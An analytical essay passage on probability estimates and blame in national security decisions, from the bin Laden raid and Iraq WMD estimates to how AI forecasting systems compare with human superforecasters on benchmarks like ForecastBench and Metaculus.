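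The chance of killing or capturing bin Laden was the chance that he was there multiplied by the chance that the team would get him if he was. None of the accounts gives a figure for the team's chance of success. McRaven at first told Obama that he did not know whether the mission was possible. He asked for three weeks of rehearsals, and then said that it was. If we assume the SEALs had a 90 percent chance, Obama's estimate of 50 percent that bin Laden was there gives an overall chance of 45 percent, and the advisers' average estimate of 69 percent gives 62 percent.

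This gap could have changed the decision. At 45 percent, the raid is worth ordering only if the harm from failure would be less than about four-fifths of the benefit from success. At 62 percent, it is worth ordering even if the harm would be 1.6 times the benefit. Obama's low estimate made the raid harder to justify, so his decision to order it suggests that he valued success very highly.

Failure could also mean very different things. If bin Laden was absent, the team could leave quickly, and the United States would have to deal with an angry Pakistan afterward. If Pakistani troops trapped the team, the Americans might have to fight the forces of a nuclear-armed ally or end up in Pakistani prisons. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, feared that Pakistan would respond by cutting the supply route to the war in Afghanistan.

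These dangers made an air strike attractive. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, preferred a drone strike, which would put no Americans on the ground. But after a strike, nobody could have confirmed that bin Laden was dead, and any documents might have burned. Bombs could also have killed the women and children in the compound, perhaps without bin Laden being there at all. Doubt about his presence therefore favored a raid, even though doubt about Pakistan's reaction favored a strike. Obama reduced the risk from Pakistan by insisting that the team be able to fight its way out, and planners added helicopters and troops.

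At the last full meeting, on 28 April, advisers divided mainly over these wider risks, according to Hickok. Hillary Clinton, Panetta and Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, backed the raid. Gates, Cartwright, Vice President Joe Biden and Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, opposed it. The advisers' percentages are a poor predictor of this split. Morell's estimate was only 60 percent, but he supported the raid, as did Clapper, who thought the percentages meant little.

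### A pessimist who acted

*Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, a later paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, finds that the raid counts slightly against Obama's judgment, though most people count it among his greatest successes. The paper measures relative foresight, or how well leaders anticipate the consequences of their choices compared with others who have similar information. It compares people facing the same question because a raw Brier score depends on how hard the question is. Someone forecasting whether it will rain in a desert will nearly always score better than someone forecasting for a stormy mountain, whatever their skill.

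Obama's 50 percent estimate has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The other estimates in the comparison are 40, 60, 70, 80 and 95 percent. The average score for all six, including Obama's, is 0.15, and the standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, is 0.14. Obama's score was 0.74 standard deviations worse than average, and only the red team's 40 percent estimate had a worse score.

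They call this a negative signal but not a conclusive one, and the caution is necessary because a single case can change the measure a great deal. If bin Laden had not been in the house, Obama's score would still have been 0.25, but the average would have been 0.47, and he would have looked wiser than almost everyone around him. They reach the opposite result for his 2009 decision to send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan. That policy failed, and Obama had doubted it more than his generals did, so the case counts in favor of his foresight.

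The measure also leaves out the question Obama may have judged best, which was whether the SEALs could get out safely. He trusted that they could, while Gates feared disaster, and the optimists were right. Nobody put numbers on that question, so it can't be scored in the same way. Relative foresight also doesn't cover how much a leader should value success.

### Who would have taken the blame?

Obama told CBS that he had "absolutely" thought about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, in which eight servicemen died. That failure may have cost Jimmy Carter a second term. Gates raised it in the meetings, along with the 1970 raid on Son Tay, a prison camp in North Vietnam, where American troops performed well but found no prisoners. Son Tay was the closer parallel to the risk that bin Laden would not be in the compound, which Obama put at 50-50.

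On 28 April, Obama asked everyone in the room for advice, including the aides along the wall. If the raid had failed, four senior officials could have truthfully said they had advised against it. Because it succeeded, their dissent did Obama no harm, and he told CBS that the doubters had made the plan sharper. Gates was also open about his doubts, though his emphasis changed. Banusiewicz's military press report, *Gates*, quotes him as saying two weeks after the raid that he had had "real reservations about the intelligence", but that the team had been on board with the decision. In his memoir, he stressed the war in Afghanistan, which he called his highest priority.

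Refusing to act could also have brought blame. According to Bowden's *The Hunt For 'Geronimo'*, Panetta told Obama to ask himself what average Americans would say if they learned that he had passed up the best chance in years to get bin Laden. Because the estimates varied, critics could have asked why Obama had ignored the 40 percent estimate if the raid had failed, or the 95 percent estimate if he had held back and bin Laden had escaped.

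Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that Obama may have said "50-50" partly to protect himself from criticism, and Hickok suggests that a low figure would also make a success look bolder. There is no direct evidence of either motive. Obama used the figure with his advisers before the raid, so he did not invent it for television, but even in a private meeting a president may think about how he will be judged later.

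The more public argument was about a memo that Panetta wrote by hand at 10:35 a.m. on 29 April, after Tom Donilon, the national security adviser, telephoned with Obama's decision. *Bin Laden's Death Warrant* (2012) reproduces the text. Panetta wrote that the president had decided to proceed with the assault, and that the "timing, operational decision making and control are in Admiral McRaven's hands". He added that the approval was based on "the risk profile presented to the President" and that any additional risks had to go back to Obama. The orders were to get bin Laden "and if he is not there, to get out".

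The memo became public a year later, during Obama's reelection campaign. Michael Mukasey, attorney general under George W. Bush, called the passage a "responsibility-escape clause" and argued in *Obama and the bin Laden Bragging Rights* that if the mission had gone wrong, the fault would have been McRaven's and not the president's. Fox News' *Did WH plan to shield Obama if Bin Laden raid went wrong?* reported the reply of a Pentagon spokesman, Captain John Kirby, who said Panetta had written the memo only to record the decision and had sent it to nobody. Mukasey stood by his charge. Mike Baker, a former CIA officer, told Fox that such memos were now standard procedure in Washington. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Is Barack Osama taking too much credit for the assassination* (2012) countered that the clause would have done Obama more political harm than good.

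The wording partly supports Mukasey. Panetta tied the approval to the risks already presented, which left room to blame McRaven if he had gone ahead after learning of a new danger. But the memo opens with the president's decision, so it would have been a poor way for Obama to avoid blame. McRaven saw nothing unusual in the arrangement. He said that Obama had always left the military side to him, and he used that freedom to postpone the raid by a day because of fog and heat.

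The memo would also have done little to protect Panetta. As he explained in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary Panetta Media Availabilities on the One Year Anniversary* (2012), the CIA had formal control of the operation, and he oversaw it from the agency's headquarters. McRaven had orders to leave if the SEALs found an empty house. The hard questions would then have gone to the CIA, whose team leader had been 95 percent sure bin Laden was there, and to Obama, who had sent men into Pakistan on odds he called a coin flip.

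## Who was blamed when human forecasts failed?

The Abbottabad raid succeeded, so no inquiry made the CIA defend its estimate of 95 percent or Obama defend his of 50 percent. Inquiries did follow two earlier failures. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators faulted American intelligence agencies for giving too little weight to the evidence they had. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and failed to find the weapons it had gone to war over, other investigators faulted the agencies for overstating the evidence that those weapons existed. The main report on each failure came out in July 2004.

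### Missing the September 11 attacks

On 6 August 2001 the CIA gave President George W. Bush a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which gave no probability or date for an attack. The agency had learned in 2000 that a future hijacker had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put him on a watch list until late August 2001. Critics called this a failure to "connect the dots".

Warning signs are much easier to interpret after the event. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), note that people who know an event happened tend to exaggerate how far they saw it coming. After an attack, officials find it very hard to recall how likely it seemed the day before. Analysts also get little credit for warnings that work. The notes to Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a study of why intelligence fails, describe a case in which an attacker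 who has lost the advantage of surprise calls off the attack, making the correct warning look like a false alarm.

The bipartisan 9/11 Commission said it did not aim to blame individuals. It described failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management across the agencies, two administrations and Congress. The CIA's inspector general was more willing to name people, and recommended that panels consider whether George Tenet, the agency's former director, and other officials should be disciplined. Porter Goss, who succeeded Tenet, decided in 2005 not to convene the panels.

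### What the agencies wrote about Iraq

In September 2002, while the United States was debating war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the committee's later account, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the intelligence agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, and their last full assessment dated from December 2000. Congress voted to authorize force about ten days after the agencies finished the estimate.

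The classified *Key Judgments* (2002) begin with "We judge that" Iraq has continued its weapons programs. The next sentence states without that qualifier that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and adds that Iraq, "if left unchecked", "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs, but judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest, as it had before the 1991 Gulf War. This made the estimate hard to disprove, because finding no weapons was also consistent with it.

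The public version was worded more firmly. CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released the same month, opens with "Iraq has continued" and omits "We judge that". An appendix from the Parliament of Australia, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, underlines the wording missing from the public version, including the admission about gaps in the evidence.

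In July 2004 a Senate committee found that the main prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). It mostly blamed poor analytical tradecraft, the way analysts weigh and present evidence (PBS NewsHour, 2004, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*). It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. In March 2005 a presidential commission went further, calling the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about the weapons. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, covers the claims that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and possessed biological weapons.

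Stuart Cohen, who was acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council when it issued the estimate, had defended it in a statement that ProCon reproduces. He still believed that the agencies had been "on solid ground". He noted that they had high confidence in their judgments on chemical and biological weapons, but only moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Those labels barely qualify the sentence about what Baghdad "has". A flat assertion that proves false gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The same claim made at 75 percent probability would have scored 0.56.

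### Did the mistake cause the war?

Everyone now agrees that the analysts were wrong about the weapons. People disagree about how much this mattered.

Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, thinks the intelligence agencies' estimate mattered rather little to the decision to invade Iraq. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), a post on a political science blog, quotes his argument that Bush would have seen the case for invasion "stood on its head" had he read the estimate. The agencies had concluded that, short of an American invasion, Saddam Hussein would probably neither attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction nor pass any to terrorists. They also did not believe that Iraq was an ally of al-Qaeda. Pillar was defending his own profession, but some of the timing supports him. Senators asked for the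 estimate when the White House was already making the case for war. CIA director George Tenet's remark that the case on weapons was a "slam dunk", the best-known example of bad advice to Bush, dates from December 2002, two months after Congress had voted to authorize the war.

Betts argued long before Iraq that intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure. On this view, the worst failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, and leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, calls this neglect, and also uses the term for leaders who pick out only the analyses that support a view they already hold.

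The Senate committee returned to the subject in 2008 and compared officials' prewar statements with the intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reported that some of the inaccurate statements were not based on the agencies' judgments. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* that four Republicans on the committee, led by Christopher Bond, called the report a waste of time and accused Democrats of cherry-picking themselves. The White House said it regretted the faulty information.

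Blaming the war on bad intelligence assumes that the president relied on it. If he had already decided on war, a correct estimate might not have stopped him, which makes the analysts' error less important but still an error. The fairest reading treats the agencies' judgments on weapons and on al-Qaeda separately. The agencies were wrong about the weapons and gave the administration material it could use, but they were closer to the truth about the links with al-Qaeda, where officials went beyond what the agencies had written.

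The political scientist Robert Jervis took a position between these two. He argued that the analysts' inferences about the weapons were mostly reasonable, given how Iraq had behaved, and that better work would have made them less certain but would not have changed their conclusion. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) cites Jervis for the point that a judgment can be wrong without being unreasonable. That seems right about the analysts' conclusion, but it doesn't excuse how certain they were.

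Less certainty from the intelligence agencies might not have changed Bush's decision to invade Iraq, but it could have affected the timing. A president willing to invade at any probability above 50 percent that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons would still have invaded at 75 percent. But United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were still working there in March 2003. If the agencies had put the probability at 75 percent and added that a few more months of inspections could change it substantially, waiting would have looked much more valuable. Because they had written that Iraq "has" the weapons, officials could treat each empty site as proof of concealment.

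### How blame for one error shapes the next estimate

Critics attack intelligence agencies for missing a threat, and then other critics attack them for a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern accountability ping-pong. Each time, the agencies change how much evidence they need before they sound a warning, but they do not get any better at telling real threats from false ones.

They use the example of spotting which authoritarian regimes are about to become unstable. Suppose analysts give each regime an evidence score. Stable regimes average 0 and unstable ones 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the scores overlap. Among 100 regimes of each kind, analysts who warn at any score above 0.25 will miss 11 unstable regimes and raise 40 false alarms. If Congress then criticizes them for the false alarms and they raise the cutoff to 1.25, they will miss 40 unstable regimes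 and raise 11 false alarms.

| Analysts | Unstable regimes missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid of another miss | 11 | 40 | 51 |
| Afraid of another false alarm | 40 | 11 | 51 |
| Better at telling the groups apart (averages 0 and 2), still afraid of a miss | 11 | 23 | 34 |

Only the analysts in the last row have improved. Tetlock and Mellers stress that nobody knows how much the real agencies could improve, because nobody has been scoring their forecasts.

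According to a story in Betts's notes, worried colleagues brought predictions of war every year to a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. The official denied them every time, and said in retirement, "I was only wrong twice."

People who raise a false alarm may not be believed the next time, even when they are right. In May 1973 Israeli commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely than they did that October, but no attack came. As a result, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers. By October he could no longer persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts took this account from Michael Handel, a historian of the war.

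The Iraq estimate was probably in part an overreaction to September 11, but the attacks more plausibly made the agencies surer of a view they already held. Their December 2000 assessment was titled *Iraq: Steadily Pursuing WMD Capabilities*. An older embarrassment may have mattered more. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden far more than the agencies knew, and the 2002 estimate cited this as a reason to assume that much was still hidden.

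By 2011 the memory of Iraq was lowering some estimates, including Michael Morell's estimate of the probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. Opinion on sharing secrets also reversed. After September 11, reformers pushed agencies to share data, and some criticized the CIA for staying off a common network. In 2010 a soldier copied thousands of confidential documents from that network and gave them to WikiLeaks, which made the CIA's refusal look wise.

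Analysts still stung by a missed attack may raise an estimate above the president's threshold for acting, without anyone telling an outright lie. The president then can't tell whether the estimate changed because of new evidence or because of the last congressional hearing.

### How advisers protect themselves

Overstating the worst case is one defense, mostly against the charge of having missed something. An analyst who dreads an attack with nuclear weapons and wants the president to take it seriously may raise its probability because it would be so harmful. Tetlock and Mellers cite the view, which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, that even a 1 percent chance of such weapons was too much to tolerate. In the threshold formula, acting at 1 percent makes sense if the harm avoided is 99 times the harm done by acting needlessly. Politicians are free to defend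 that ratio in public, but Tetlock and Mellers object to pressing analysts to raise the 1 percent estimate so that nobody has to defend the ratio.

Vagueness protects against both kinds of criticism, and agencies have used it far more. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports that 96 percent of the key judgments in declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 had no clear numerical equivalent. Tetlock and Mellers think a rational agency would write this way if politicians were going to blame it for unpredictable events. Its estimates would be as informative as it could honestly make them, but so qualified and open-ended that no event could prove them wrong.

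In an invented example about North Korea, analysts write that the regime will "quite likely" continue its threats, that the succession raises "the possibility" of a sharp shift toward either confrontation or conciliation, and that the new leaders will "probably" try to establish themselves early because that is when a coup is most likely. The analysts could claim to have been right whether North Korea changed nothing, attacked Seoul or opened its economy, or its leaders were overthrown.

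Elastic redefinition means reinterpreting a vague estimate after the event so that it seems to have been right. General Lemnitzer came close to it when he described the Bay of Pigs landing as having a fair chance "of a lower grade". The Iraq estimate could also be reinterpreted this way. The agencies had forecast that Iraq would have a nuclear weapon within the decade "if left unchecked", and the invasion removed that condition, so nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

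Agencies give more respectable reasons for avoiding numbers. They say that numbers are falsely precise, that words reflect uncertainty better, and that probabilities do not apply to unique events. Tetlock and Mellers take only the last reason seriously, because there is no table of past cases for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union. They answer that scoring many such judgments together would still show how imprecise analysts' knowledge is. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar case in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014), arguing that without a record of who was right, analysts have less reason to build a career on accuracy.

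Friedman, who has spoken with hundreds of practitioners, is more charitable about motives. He thinks most are trying to do the job well, and that deliberate evasion is mainly a habit of people at the top. Leaders also benefit from vague estimates, which leave them free to do what they prefer.

### Does the public punish a precise estimate more?

Some analysts keep their forecasts vague because they expect more blame if a clear forecast fails. Friedman tests this belief in chapter 5 of *War and Chance* with an experiment and a review of past cases that people regard as intelligence failures. He concludes that vagueness may instead bring more blame, because it lets critics make a judgment look worse than it was. Suppose analysts privately put the chance of an attack at 30 percent but write only that it is "possible". If the attack happens, a hostile senator can say that they dismissed the danger,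 which would be harder if they had written "30 percent".

Heard's more cautious summary of the historical evidence is that officials have been blamed for failing to engage seriously with uncertainty about as often as for being specific. This even split is weaker evidence that precision is safe than it looks, because clear estimates have been rare. If 96 of every 100 judgments are vague and half of the blame falls on them, then each clear judgment attracts 24 times as much blame as each vague one. This comparison is rough, since an estimate can be specific without containing a number, as the one on Iraq was. Still, a list of past failures can't settle the question, and experiments are a better test because they can hold everything else equal.

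Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, ran two experiments on whether forecasters keep more credibility with numbers than with words. The results depended on the kind of forecast:

| Forecast and outcome | Which did more for credibility? |
|---|---|
| Low probability, and the event happened | Numbers |
| Low probability, and the event did not happen | Words |
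| High probability | No difference |

The first row resembles September 11 if analysts had rated an attack unlikely, and a number would have helped them in that case. The Iraq estimate belongs in the last row, where a number would have made no difference. The second row is a problem for reformers because most unlikely events do not happen, so an analyst who uses only words will usually seem slightly more credible. Collins and Mandel measured credibility, which is not the same as blame in a congressional hearing, and none of the forecasts in their study had led to a war.

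They also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse. This may partly explain why words appeal to advisers who want to influence a decision without being held to a forecast.

### What a leader gains by pointing at the advisers

In July 2003, as it became clear that the weapons were missing, the White House released excerpts from the classified estimate. Three days later King (2003), a Republican congressman from New York, put them in the Congressional Record to answer what he called baseless charges against Bush. He said the excerpts showed "the consensus view of our intelligence agencies". The release helped Bush, but it also let reporters read the dissents and qualifications that the public version had lacked.

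The order of the inquiries probably helped Bush more. The Senate committee judged the analysts in July 2004 but did not finish judging the policymakers until June 2008. Bush set up the presidential commission in February 2004, gave it until after that year's election to report, and did not authorize it to examine how officials had used the intelligence. Tenet resigned in June 2004, and Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. In a speech a year later, Bush said, "I'm responsible for the decision to go into Iraq", but blamed the agencies for the error, saying that much of the intelligence had been wrong.

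Obama did something similar on a smaller scale in 2014, when he told *60 Minutes* that Clapper had acknowledged underestimating what was happening in Syria, where the Islamic State had grown. LobeLog's *ISIS and the Politics of Surprise* says this sounded like "gratuitous blame-shifting", but adds that Obama generally used intelligence well. An article published by the CIA describes lawmakers and officials who made accusations of politicized intelligence because doing so helped them in a policy fight. *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003), a memorandum from the agency's training center, treats such friction as normal and says policymakers see criticizing analysts as part of their job, especially when an assessment complicates their plans.

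One explanation is that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that they do so because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. A leader risks little by blaming an agency that works in secret and can rarely answer back. The agency then has more reason to be vague, which may hurt the next president.

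Kennedy's popularity rose after he publicly took responsibility for the Bay of Pigs, which suggests that leaders do not always do better by blaming their advisers. However, the crisis may have raised his popularity anyway.

The evidence is better on advice that the public hears before a decision. In a survey experiment, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (*Listening to the Generals*, 2013) told some Americans that senior officers supported a proposed use of force and told others that the officers opposed it. Opposition lowered public support by about seven percentage points, while endorsement raised it by about three. The study did not measure whom people would blame after a defeat, but a president who overrides the generals starts with less support and would probably have less left if the operation failed. That gives presidents a reason to want the generals' agreement before they act, and to accept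 agreement as vague as "a fair chance".

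## How good are AI forecasts, and who in government uses them?

A president who asks an AI system about an operation will get a probability instead of a phrase like "a fair chance". The probability helps only if similar forecasts have proved accurate. By late 2026 the best AI systems could forecast ordinary political and economic questions about as well as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast the questions leaders face in a crisis.

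### From a question to a percentage

The leading AI forecasters use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's training ends on a particular date, so builders connect it to a news search to find later information. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a full system of this kind that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

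Suppose someone asks the program whether a government will fall within three months. It starts several agents, which are copies of a language model working separately. Each agent searches the news, uses the results to choose its next search, and then estimates a probability. These estimates can differ widely because one agent may miss an important article and another may start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before).

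Averaging several AI forecasts of the same question works well. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and pick a final figure, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervising model that looks for points of disagreement, searches for facts that might settle them, and then gives an estimate.

The last step is a statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. An event with a true probability of 85 percent, for example, may get a forecast of 60 percent. One simple version of the correction raises the odds to a power. If the power is two, a forecast of 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. A forecast of 50 percent stays the same, and 40 percent falls to 31 percent.

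The correction could change a decision. For a president whose threshold for acting is 40 percent, the uncorrected forecast makes the choice a toss-up, while the corrected one favors not acting. Builders can learn how strong the correction should be only from past questions with known answers, and a correction that suits elections and interest rates may be wrong for commando raids.

Simpler systems skip some of these steps. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs bots that search the news, put the same question to a model five times and combine the answers. Metaculus instructs the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. It also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice suited the site's spring 2026 tournament, where 67 percent of the yes-or-no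 questions ended in "no".

### Have AI systems caught up with the best people?

The main comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who, with Barbara Mellers, described accountability ping-pong. ForecastBench's questions are about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from four forecasting platforms.

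Scores run from 0 to 100. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always right gets 100. Leaving aside an adjustment for difficulty, the score is 100 × (1 − √*b*), where *b* is the Brier score. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these overall scores:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with measured records among the best in forecasting tournaments | 68.9 |
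| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

A forecaster who gave a 68.9 percent chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9. That is a lot better than guessing, but far from certainty. Untuned models, the kind an official would use by typing a question into a chatbot, scored slightly below ordinary people in the table. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts untuned models only about six months behind the specialized systems and expects them to match top forecasters by the end of the year.

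In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system came from Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. The figures for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14 to 16 percent. These results are consistent with equal skill but do not prove it, and the institute did not claim that AI had pulled ahead.

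AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only those questions. This is not very surprising, since looking up figures and working out base rates helps with dataset questions. The institute thought it more significant that Cassi's system had also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

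Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected later that month in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main complaint is sound. The superforecasters had answered the questions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update. AI entrants have kept improving since then and have answered different questions. Good Judgment normally has its forecasters discuss and revise their estimates, and it cites a randomized trial in which teams beat individuals. It also doubted that the market questions tested much judgment, one of which asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

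The institute had already conceded much of this in the July article, where it warned that comparing new AI forecasts with old human ones "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". It promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall, and in October Harford reported that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. Alexander, who had talked to people at the institute, was still citing the July result on 19 November.

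A stronger objection is that entrants may be doing little more than copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows them the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reanalyzed more than 423,000 forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entries. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. The superforecasters had the prices too, so copying does not make the comparison between them and the AI systems unfair, but both had help from a crowd of other forecasters.

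### A live contest between people and bots

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these problems. Each season its professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions. The professionals can read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots cannot see. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened, divided by the professionals'. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record:

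| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave an event a 60 percent chance and it happened, the bots would score −20 by giving it 49 percent and −0.26 by giving it 59.8 percent. The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, the professionals' lead as a team had been large and statistically clear. The best professionals still had an edge as individuals in 2026, taking the top four places in a combined ranking.

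The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

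The best AI systems can therefore reasonably be treated as about equal to top human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months. They are also much faster and cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, while a president in a crisis may have hours. But Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, so users still need to find the good systems rather than poll every one available.

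### What do the tests leave out?

Average scores barely distinguish forecasters who warn of rare disasters from those who don't. Suppose two of 100 crises lead to war. A forecaster who gives a 2 percent chance of war every time has a Brier score of 0.0196, and one who says zero every time has 0.0200. On the scale of 0 to 100, they get 86.0 and 85.9. But a president who takes precautions against any risk of war of 1 percent or more would take them in all 100 crises when relying on the first forecaster and in none when relying on the second. ForecastBench is particularly weak at measuring this difference because, by Dominus's count, half of its market questions already have prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent.

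Many crises also have few precedents, and ForecastBench only partly tests forecasts of such events. Its dataset questions have long historical records, but some of its market questions, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire, have little relevant history. Metaculus also includes questions on geopolitics and nuclear risks. Its bots benefit from assuming that the status quo will usually continue, but a forecaster can follow that rule, be right most of the time and still miss wars, as did the British official who denied every prediction of war and was wrong only twice.

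Neither test covers secret information. In 2011 a news search would have found nothing about a tall man pacing a compound in Abbottabad, and there would have been no market price to consult. Such prices account for much of the models' accuracy on market questions. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price, barely better than always saying 50 percent. With it, they scored 68.1, and they would have scored about 71 by copying it unchanged. These basic models lack the research tools of the best systems, so the figures probably exaggerate how badly a good system would do without a price. An intelligence agency could also give a model its classified files. But weighing an intercepted phone call against a satellite photograph is a separate skill, and a good score on public questions is only indirect evidence of it.

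The tests do not measure how well forecasts hold up when someone is trying to mislead the forecaster, though some questions about geopolitics involve governments that lie. Averaging many runs removes only the errors that differ from run to run. If half of the variance in a run's error came from sources that all the runs share, such as a planted news story, averaging ten runs would cut the total variance by 45 percent, and no number of runs could cut it by more than half. Relying on market prices has a similar weakness, because a hostile government could move the price on a thinly traded question with a few bets.

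Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system did only as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters were 100 percent sure of a rate cut and market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the market was also nearly right. A 92 percent forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, where zero is perfect.

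The most serious gap concerns questions that depend on the leader's own choice. Suppose forecasters think there is a 40 percent chance that the president will order a strike. They expect war with a probability of 50 percent if the strike goes ahead and 10 percent if it does not. Their forecast of war is then

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 percent.

This is a good answer for a journalist but useless to the president, who needs the 50 and the 10. Forecasters call these conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year before he wrote, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, and they expected a better measurement within months. Companies already sell conditional forecasts.

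Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. If presidents mostly order strikes when the other side is about to attack, war will follow strikes more often even if the strikes do nothing to cause it. The president needs to know what the strike itself would change. Researchers cannot rerun a real crisis to find out, so the institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Freeciv is much simpler than a confrontation between nuclear powers, but it may at least show whether AI systems can distinguish what a decision causes from what tends to follow it.

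AI forecasts have the best record on questions such as whether another government will hold an election, and much less of a record on whether a secret raid would succeed or how an enemy would respond.

### Who in government uses AI forecasts?

There is better evidence of official interest in forecasting than of leaders using AI forecasts. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments that produced Friedman's nearly one million geopolitical forecasts, but people made those forecasts. RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, has a forecasting program whose platform is one of the four that supply ForecastBench's market questions. Alur and colleagues mention in passing that militaries use forecasting to assess threats and predict conflicts, but they do not describe any military using a system like theirs.

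*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a RAND paper for government analysts, proposes fitting forecasting methods into intelligence agencies' existing techniques, such as scenario planning and red teams, to complement those techniques rather than replace them. The proposal is about forecasting in general, not AI specifically, but Harford gives a reason the same approach would suit AI forecasts. A planning exercise is valuable partly because officials have to think through what might happen, and they miss that if they only read the result.

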